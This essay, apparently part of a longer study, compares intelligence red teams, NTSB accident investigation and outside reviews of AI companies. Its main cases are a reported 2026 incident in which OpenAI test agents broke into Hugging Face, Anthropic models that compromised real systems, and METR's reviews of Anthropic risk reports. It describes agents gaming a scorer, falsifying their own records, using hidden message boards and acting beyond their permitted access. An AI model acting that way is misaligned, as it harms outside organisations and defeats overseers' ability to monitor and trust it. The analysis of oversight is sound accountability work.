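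Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger unit could have persuaded commanders so unwilling to listen. They may be right about September 2023. But Aman had the second version of the attack plan in 2022, and a better-staffed unit could have spent a year testing the claim that Hamas could not carry it out.

Israelis are still arguing over who was responsible. *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures* (Swan, 2026) reports that the dismissed officer allegedly called the warnings "completely imaginary", although Hanauer and Connell attribute those words to an officer in Unit 8200. *'Targeted killing'* (Ganot, 2026) describes court files in which Gaza's intelligence chief argues that he is being punished for wider failures, while the army cites serious errors of his own. *The October 7 Attack* (Wyss, 2024) likewise found accumulated problems rather than a single cause.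 Punishing one officer may be fair, but it would not explain why so many others agreed with him.

### Experiments on assigned dissent

Psychologists and management researchers have tested whether it helps to appoint someone to disagree. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986), Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan had groups of business students work on a company's strategy using one of three procedures. With devil's advocacy, some members made a recommendation and the others attacked it. With dialectical inquiry, the others also made a rival recommendation based on opposite assumptions. The consensus groups talked until they agreed.

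Both adversarial procedures led to better recommendations than consensus did and brought out better assumptions, with dialectical inquiry doing best on assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together. Given these results, the Israeli unit's friction with the analysts is to be expected.

Charles Schwenk pooled the earlier experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. On average, people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after receiving only an expert's recommendation. Dialectical inquiry had no clear advantage over the expert's advice.

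*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by the Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth with Brown and Rogers, compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group did not know the first advocate's real opinion, knew that the second disagreed with the assigned position, and knew that the third agreed with it. People came up with more and better solutions after hearing the sincere dissenter than after hearing any of the advocates. The third kind is the most relevant to the Israeli unit, because assigning the role still seemed to weaken the effect even though the advocate was sincere and the group knew it.

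In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. Arguing with an advocate may let the majority practise defending its view without pressure to reconsider it. Members can then feel that they have heard the other side. A sincere dissenter is harder to dismiss because the others have to explain to themselves why a competent colleague disagrees.

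Groups often look for information that supports the option they already prefer. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) tested whether real disagreement and devil's advocacy reduce this bias, using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Half the groups also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search, partly by making the groups less confident.

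### What a dissent tells the listener

Simple arithmetic shows why the role of devil's advocate itself weakens a warning. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 2% chance of an attack in the next month. An analyst who speaks up only when worried would object 60% of the time if an attack were coming and 5% of the time if not. The objection is twelve times as likely if an attack is coming, so it should raise the commander's estimate to about 20%.

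If the objection instead comes from a unit that must always argue the opposite, the commander learns nothing from the objection itself, because the unit would object whether or not an attack was coming. The estimate stays at 2%. Only the unit's evidence and reasoning can change it, so the commander has to read the paper carefully. Kuperwasser thinks the Israeli unit lost influence mainly because people recognised that its contrary assessments did not necessarily reflect what it believed.

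Repetition might have given the unit's head a way round this. Raising the same subject four times in a week was informative if he did not normally do so. But a busy minister would have had to know the unit's habits to notice.

The experiments are weak evidence about armies and companies. Most of the participants were students who met once, had no superior in the room, and faced no consequences if they were wrong. The 2002 study used working adults, but its groups were also temporary. The experiments could overstate the benefits of a devil's advocate, because a real one criticises the same colleagues for years, and they may learn to ignore the criticism. They could also understate the benefits, because a permanent unit can gather evidence that students in a single session cannot. The experiments make it plausible that the Israeli unit's role hurt its credibility, but they can't show that a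 sincere dissenter of the same rank would have succeeded.

The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* recommends training all analysts to question assumptions, so that agencies don't depend on "lone designated contrarians". That would produce more sincere dissent, but Aman's officers dismissed the sincere dissent they already had, so Aman would also have needed to require somebody to answer it.

### The bin Laden reassessment

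Marchio (2023) recounts in *Analytical Tradecraft* that American intelligence agencies tried to create their own devil's advocacy programme after the 1973 war. They used a different kind of challenge in 2011, after the CIA traced a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The agency suspected that Osama bin Laden lived there, but nobody had managed to identify him. Peter Bergen's *Manhunt* (2012) describes how Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, had a few analysts new to the case review the evidence shortly before President Obama had to decide on a raid.

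Leiter asked these reviewers for their own estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there, and did not require them to oppose the CIA. Their estimates went as low as 40%, while some CIA analysts put the chance at 90% or more. The reviewers also looked for other explanations of the evidence and found none that fitted better. Obama treated the odds as roughly even and ordered the raid, which killed bin Laden.

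The review gave Obama a better idea of how uncertain the evidence was, though it didn't change the decision. The raid's success doesn't prove that the lower estimates were wrong, because if there was a 40% chance that bin Laden was there, a raid would still have found him two times in five. The review also had two practical advantages over the Israeli unit's papers. The reviewers were giving their real opinions, and the president was about to make a decision that depended on them. Israel's leaders faced no such deadline in September 2023 and could leave the unit's papers unanswered.

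### Testing a system and testing a decision

Leiter's reviewers were a red team that attacked a decision, looking for faults in the evidence and reasoning behind it. Red teams at AI companies usually attack a system and try to make it fail. They can easily demonstrate a success because others can repeat the attack. A red team that attacks a decision can rarely prove its case in advance, so its success depends much more on who is listening.

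The Israeli army could have used both kinds before October 2023. To test its defences, it could have played out the Jericho Wall plan in a war game against the troops actually stationed near Gaza, as Hanauer and Connell suggest. To test its decision to station so few troops there, it needed to challenge the belief that Hamas was deterred. The war game had the advantage of not requiring anyone to agree that Hamas intended to attack. If the defences had collapsed in the game, commanders would have had a reason to strengthen them even if they thought an attack unlikely.

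AI companies do a lot of the first kind of testing. Before OpenAI releases a model, for example, it has specialists try to get past the safeguards, perhaps by disguising a request for help with a weapon as part of a story. If a trick works, engineers can reproduce it, change the safeguards and try again. This is closer to a submarine auditor's work than to the Israeli unit's, because the argument is usually about how to fix a fault that everyone can see.

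Somebody still has to decide whether the remaining faults are acceptable. Suppose the testers get past the safeguards once in every thousand attempts. Managers may conclude that this is good enough because few people would try so often, or because the model's answers would not help them much. More attempts to break the safeguards would not test either assumption, so a different red team would have to examine the argument for releasing the model.

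Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when its alignment stress-testing team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in the company's safety work, reviewed a pilot report arguing that its models posed very little risk of sabotage. Outside reviewers also examined the argument. The internal team could agree or disagree with the report, so its role was closer to that of Leiter's analysts than to a devil's advocate's. Its members still worked for the company whose argument they were reviewing, as the Israeli unit's staff worked for Aman. Managers can learn which objections the members of such a team believe by asking each of them, before any discussion, how likely the report's conclusion is to be wrong.

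## Outside investigation of the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, during a test at OpenAI, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done. The agreed terms did not cover how the company had run the test or why it took a week to notice the break-in. By contrast, American air accident investigators choose their own questions and have a legal right to the evidence.

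### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB began work in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Since 1975 it has been a fully separate agency, because its investigators may have to criticise the regulator. After the 737 MAX crashes, for example, the NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider its assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure immediately and correctly.

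An airline must notify the board immediately of any accident, and of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt. Until the board takes custody, the airline must preserve its records and leave the wreckage alone, except to rescue people or prevent further harm. Investigators send the flight recorders to the board's own laboratory. They can also enter the site, copy documents and subpoena witnesses.

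The board has only about 400 staff, so it borrows expertise through its party system. It invites organisations such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union to lend technical specialists, who work in groups under an NTSB investigator. The FAA takes part by right. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers, and may not discuss the investigation publicly without permission. They help establish the facts and can propose conclusions, but the board's staff analyse the evidence and its members vote on the probable cause. RAND researchers hired by the board in the late 1990s warned that parties facing lawsuits had a conflict of interest. The board accepts some of that risk to get insiders' knowledge, as the FAA does with Boeing's delegates.

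A full investigation usually takes one to two years, and the board publishes much of the factual evidence with its report. By law, nobody can use the board's report in a lawsuit for damages, although litigants can use the investigators' factual findings. The board can therefore explain an accident without deciding who pays for it. It cannot order changes. The Secretary of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days but may reject them.

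### An investigation by agreement

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures hacking skill, when about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI claimed responsibility on 21 July and arranged for an outside assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined them under contract. On 29 July they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

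1. Which models took part, and were they for testing only?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they take steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the dates the researchers could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The agreement ruled out everything else, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

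The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices. After the researchers pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and ended with about 1,300. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

OpenAI paid no fee, but the researchers used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own staff from accessing that model. The company could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms.

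### What the outsiders added

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate valid answers within hours of starting to exchange messages. But many had impossible tasks, and their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI was not running the check they were trying to defeat. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, described the attack as an attempt to steal the test solutions.

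The researchers also found that about 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications they found were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones.

These findings matter for prevention because an agent that alters its own record is changing the main evidence for any later inquiry. Flight recorders are useful partly because pilots can't easily rewrite them. If the agents had wanted only the answers, a company might have concentrated on hiding those better.

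OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day, 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report omitted the prompt OpenAI had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues summarised the prompt, which instructed agents to use only a specified weakness in the target software and warned that other methods would fail.

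The outsiders' exact contribution is hard to determine because their work also informed OpenAI's report. They did not see that report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job.

### The questions left to OpenAI

OpenAI had a warning before the attack. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system that supplies software packages, which they were already using to exchange messages. On 4 July their activity caused an outage in the system. OpenAI paused a number of tests, worked on the weakness, wiped the system and approved a restart on 7 July. By 8 July agents were again using it to communicate.

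An accident investigator would want to know who approved the restart, what they knew about the agents' earlier messages, and whether anybody objected. The Columbia and Starliner investigators asked the same kinds of questions at NASA. Wijk and colleagues could include the restart in their chronology, but their terms did not cover judging OpenAI's decisions.

OpenAI's report addresses the company's slow response. According to Forlini, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. The company admitted that its monitoring had been inadequate and that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But nobody outside OpenAI has tested its account of which signals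 its staff saw and why they did not act.

The date limits also excluded important events. OpenAI had said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, and that they compromised more of its own systems after 13 July. In September it emerged that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki in May and used it as a message board. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it.

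### Investigating agents with agents

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, and more than 30 working years to read all 1,300 transcripts if each were that length. The researchers therefore delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages of findings.

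The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the publicly released OpenAI model that had also driven about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues report that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious.

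The two reviewers could share a bias with each other and with some of the agents under investigation, creating a risk of common-cause failure. The researchers saw no sign that the analysis agents were lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They needed AI because of the amount of data, but that doesn't explain why they had to use a model involved in the incident. Running an unrelated model with downloadable weights on OpenAI's computers might have provided a partial check without sending confidential data elsewhere.

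The researchers had a good way to check whether OpenAI had given them enough data. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From the results, they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. However, OpenAI had copied the board's contents on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered those records, but could not rule it out.

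### How independent was it?

Critics argued that the team was far too small, that OpenAI had chosen the questions and the dates, and that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. Some thought METR should have refused the terms, because its participation let OpenAI claim credit for outside scrutiny. Defenders replied that OpenAI had twice invited the researchers back and given them much more data, and that the report described its limitations in detail.

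The return visits improved the report. But OpenAI could have declined to offer them, whereas an airline cannot refuse to hand over a flight recorder. Publishing the investigation's limits helps readers judge the findings, but it doesn't answer the excluded questions.

Funding is less of a concern for METR than it was for Gujarat's pollution auditors. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, apart from free use of their models, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it depends on the companies for access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they were conscious of this, and that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, which affected their judgement calls about drafting and redactions. They changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, but they stand by its substantive conclusions. Parties to an NTSB investigation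 can propose different conclusions, but they cannot demand a chance to comment on the tone of the board's analysis in return for giving investigators access.

The redactions seem to have done limited damage. The researchers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. The company allowed them to print only thirty extracts of the agents' original reasoning, so they paraphrased others. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a reason to want fuller disclosure. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for auditors to check companies against settled standards, so outsiders need to see the evidence and debate what it means, and a trusted evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute.

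The critics are mostly right that the investigation fell well short of independence, but the public would probably have been worse informed if METR had refused it. No American agency investigates AI incidents as the NTSB investigates transport accidents, so METR was not displacing a stronger inquiry. A Senate subcommittee called METR's president, among others, to its 30 September hearing on AI agent attacks. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discussed the Hugging Face attack and wider patterns of such behaviour.

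### Anthropic's four incidents

Nine days after OpenAI claimed responsibility for the attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, each affecting a different organisation. The models were meant to have no internet access, but a setup error left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic ran the tests with a company called Irregular, and that two of the organisations had not noticed anything. Those two might never have learned of the break-ins if Anthropic had not chosen to disclose them.

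Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering material to share with METR for outside review, staff discovered a set of transcripts that this search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no further case as serious.

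Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was simulated. On 9 September it said that it had relied too heavily on those statements. Its researchers had restarted the most worrying model, Claude Mythos 5, from points partway through its transcript, with the evidence changed. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

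Those experiments show what METR lost because it couldn't run OpenAI's main model. Transcripts record what a model did and wrote, but researchers need to rerun the model to find out whether it would have behaved differently in slightly different circumstances. Anthropic's analysts also looked for a cause in their own model's training and found no single cause. So far this is Anthropic's own account, and it reflects well on the newer models, which took harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the test.

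There is already one dispute about how to interpret such improvements. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* refers to a separate incident, reported by the UK government's AI Security Institute in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The models might have been better trained, or they might have recognised that they were being tested. Only the first explanation is reassuring, so it helps that an outside body had enough access to dispute it.

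METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents is broader than its agreement with OpenAI. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed.

METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. In November it published an assessment of a different subject, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. If Anthropic does the same with evidence about the incidents, METR may learn much more than it did at OpenAI but be unable to share it.

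### METR's own standard

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how such inquiries should work. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it thoroughly. The investigators would ask whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's fixes would address the cause. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggested retraining a model without some of its training data to see whether the behaviour changed. It accepted that a quick, narrow investigation could help establish basic facts.

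| | NTSB | METR's proposal | OpenAI inquiry | Anthropic inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | Compulsory notice of an accident | A serious incident in the company's log | OpenAI's invitation | Agreement with Anthropic |
| Questions | Chosen by the board | Behaviour, causes in training, adequacy of fixes | Seven agreed questions about the agents and the test | Four incidents, with wide-ranging access |
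| Evidence | Wreckage, recorders, documents and witnesses, by legal right | All the models involved, full transcripts, training data and staff | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers, but not the main model | Transcripts beyond the incidents, and staff free to share confidential information |
| Time | Usually one to two years | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, extendable |

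The OpenAI inquiry fits METR's description of a quick first investigation, but OpenAI has not announced a fuller one to follow it. Even METR's full proposal would rely on companies to cooperate, because they would still decide what to log and whom to let in, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to refuse.

### Duties to report

Some laws now require AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models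 to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, suggests five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face attack would count as a reportable incident under California's law. Most of the law's categories require death or injury, or harm from a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified records, though mostly in small trials and to fool a scorer. Air safety rules avoid much of this argument by listing particular events that an airline must report.

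A shorter deadline would also have made little difference in July, because OpenAI went public the day after it discovered its agents' role. The serious delay was the week before, when it did not know they were involved. A reporting duty might have mattered more for the wiki incident in May, if the law covered it. These laws mainly require companies to report on themselves, and none of them provides for a team to secure the evidence, as the NTSB does.

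European regulators may go further. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of both companies, possibly starting that month. Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover tests like these because it exempts research.

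If the investigations go ahead, the Commission will be able to demand information that METR could only request. But it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, so employees may be more guarded than the nine researchers who talked to METR, much as pilots were with the FAA. The Commission would be both regulator and investigator, so it would have to judge whether its own rules had been adequate. Congress ended that arrangement for American air accidents in 1975.

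## Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, which studied the Hugging Face attack after the event, also reviews Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues, with evidence, how much danger its models pose. METR published five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. In May 2026 it found that Anthropic had not adequately supported one of its conclusions. In November it judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed one of its own early-warning thresholds by July. Readers cannot fully check the November judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

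### What goes into a risk report

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers the models Anthropic had by 15 July.

In the report, Anthropic considers three main routes to catastrophe. A model might act against people's intentions while doing important work, automate or greatly accelerate research, or help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic gives evidence about the models' abilities and its own safeguards, then rates the remaining risk. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised the first risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also rated the risk from automated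 research "low", but with less confidence than before, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

The reports contain some embarrassing admissions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from August, when Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations for eleven months. The blogger thezvi says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of the exercise but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it could have kept quiet. He added the condition that it must not be leaving out the worst.

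Several people could notice if it does. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, the co-founder Sam McCandlish, oversees the policy. Under the policy, the company also circulates the unredacted report to at least 200 staff, which makes it risky for managers to include a claim that many of their engineers know is false. But an employee who spots a false claim still has to be willing to challenge it, and all of these staff depend on Anthropic for their pay.

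The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors, can require an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewer. Anthropic therefore loses some of the choice over who checks it, as polluting plants in Gujarat did when auditors were assigned to them at random. But thezvi points out that the Trust had not asked for a review of the August report when it appeared. METR reviewed that report by agreement with Anthropic.

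### The first three reviews

Anthropic's pilot report, from summer 2025, covered only sabotage, the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk very low but not negligible. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR and Anthropic's internal stress-testing team both agreed with the rating but had doubts about parts of the argument. METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and METR's methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

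In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. It agreed that the risk was very low but wanted deeper analysis in places. One concern was that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR published reviews of both the original report of 11 February and Anthropic's revision of 3 March.

The disagreement in May was sharper. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at judging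 how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one employee's blank answer as a "no", a small error that happened to favour Anthropic's conclusion. More importantly, Anthropic's argument addressed full automation but did not consider that AI might speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it.

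METR still accepted the conclusion, though it said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 after the release and by the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. That is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could not have had all of it when it decided to release the model. Waiting for evidence after release would be a poor way to find out whether a later model was dangerous.

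Anthropic planned changes to the public report in response, and METR wrote an updated review to account for them. That review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the support inadequate. METR had also recommended larger surveys with better questions, and measurements that would give earlier warning of faster progress.

### Was Anthropic's research twice as fast?

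Three months later, Anthropic addressed partial acceleration directly. Its policy sets an early-warning threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by AI itself. In its public August report, Anthropic said AI had made its research much faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the published report with the unpublished version, in which Anthropic was less definite. Anthropic's unpublished central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

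Anthropic's public wording accurately reported its best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold, which readers needed to know. Only someone who had seen both versions could point out the omission, so this is a good example of what an outside reviewer can add.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger becomes serious.

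Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market flotation that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without accepting that it had done so by July. METR's review may have influenced the announcement, but a company about to sell shares also has strong legal reasons to disclose such things.

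METR's own estimates may explain why the two could disagree. In a separate assessment published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. On those figures, AI had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 1). But researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period, so a comparison with no AI would give a higher figure, perhaps above two.

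The uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.8 and two. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a total acceleration of 1.3 or three would not have surprised METR. Applying the same 80% to those figures gives a range of about 1.2 to 2.6. METR's main measurement was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

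Outsiders had reason to suspect a doubling before the August report came out. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's public statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. Using standard economic models, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. Even if he was right, waiting for computing power to run experiments could keep researchers from making progress twice as fast.

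### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access close to an employee's, which makes the team's members embedded evaluators. Six people received company equipment, desks and internal tools similar to those that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. However, Anthropic has a redaction right, the contractual power to remove material from METR's published reports. This right covers only categories of sensitive information set in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls into them.

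Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants outsiders to see the sensitive material and publish reasoned conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has talked to other organisations, including Hugging Face.

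This was a large change from METR's usual terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses that section of the August report and was published on 20 October under an older agreement. The reviewers had only the internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers made minor clarifications and improved some of their methodology, but changed none of their conclusions.

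To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire Anthropic had filled in, one interview, and ten business days of access to the model. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR then approved the final text.

METR had much deeper access for the assessment of research acceleration, which ran from 12 August, two months before the announcement, to 29 October. METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, conducted about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa notes that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

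| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and the model | Could edit it, subject to METR's approval |
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact any non-public information; removed most of the best evidence |

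The October review had no redactions even though Anthropic had more power over it, probably because METR had seen less secret material. A lack of redactions is therefore weak evidence that a company has been open, since the reviewers may not have seen anything sensitive.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could publish its main conclusions about acceleration and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The omitted evidence included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of research bottlenecks and Anthropic's forecasts. METR reports that Anthropic wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish publicly agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

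Anthropic's reason is serious, because outsiders who worry about how fast AI is improving should not want one company to show its competitors how to go faster. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, and readers cannot tell how much of the redaction each motive explains. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation, and it is most useful for other experts to see evidence of that kind.

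Cotra, who works at METR, gives another reason to publish the evidence. If an evaluator explains what it relied on, other scientists can judge whether it did a good job, and companies find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Without that evidence, careful and lenient investigations can produce reports that look much the same.

One partial remedy would be to let somebody other than Anthropic decide whether a passage falls into an agreed category. Another would be to give the unredacted assessment to a second group of experts, who could publish whether they agreed with METR without revealing the secrets. The Trust could commission this group if its power to require reviews extends that far. The public still wouldn't see the evidence under either remedy, but readers would no longer have to rely on one organisation's judgement of it.

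Anthropic also limited what METR could find out. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had planned to let METR check how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could at least disclose that this had happened. An NRC inspector at a nuclear plant could have continued without the owner's consent.

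### How independent is METR?

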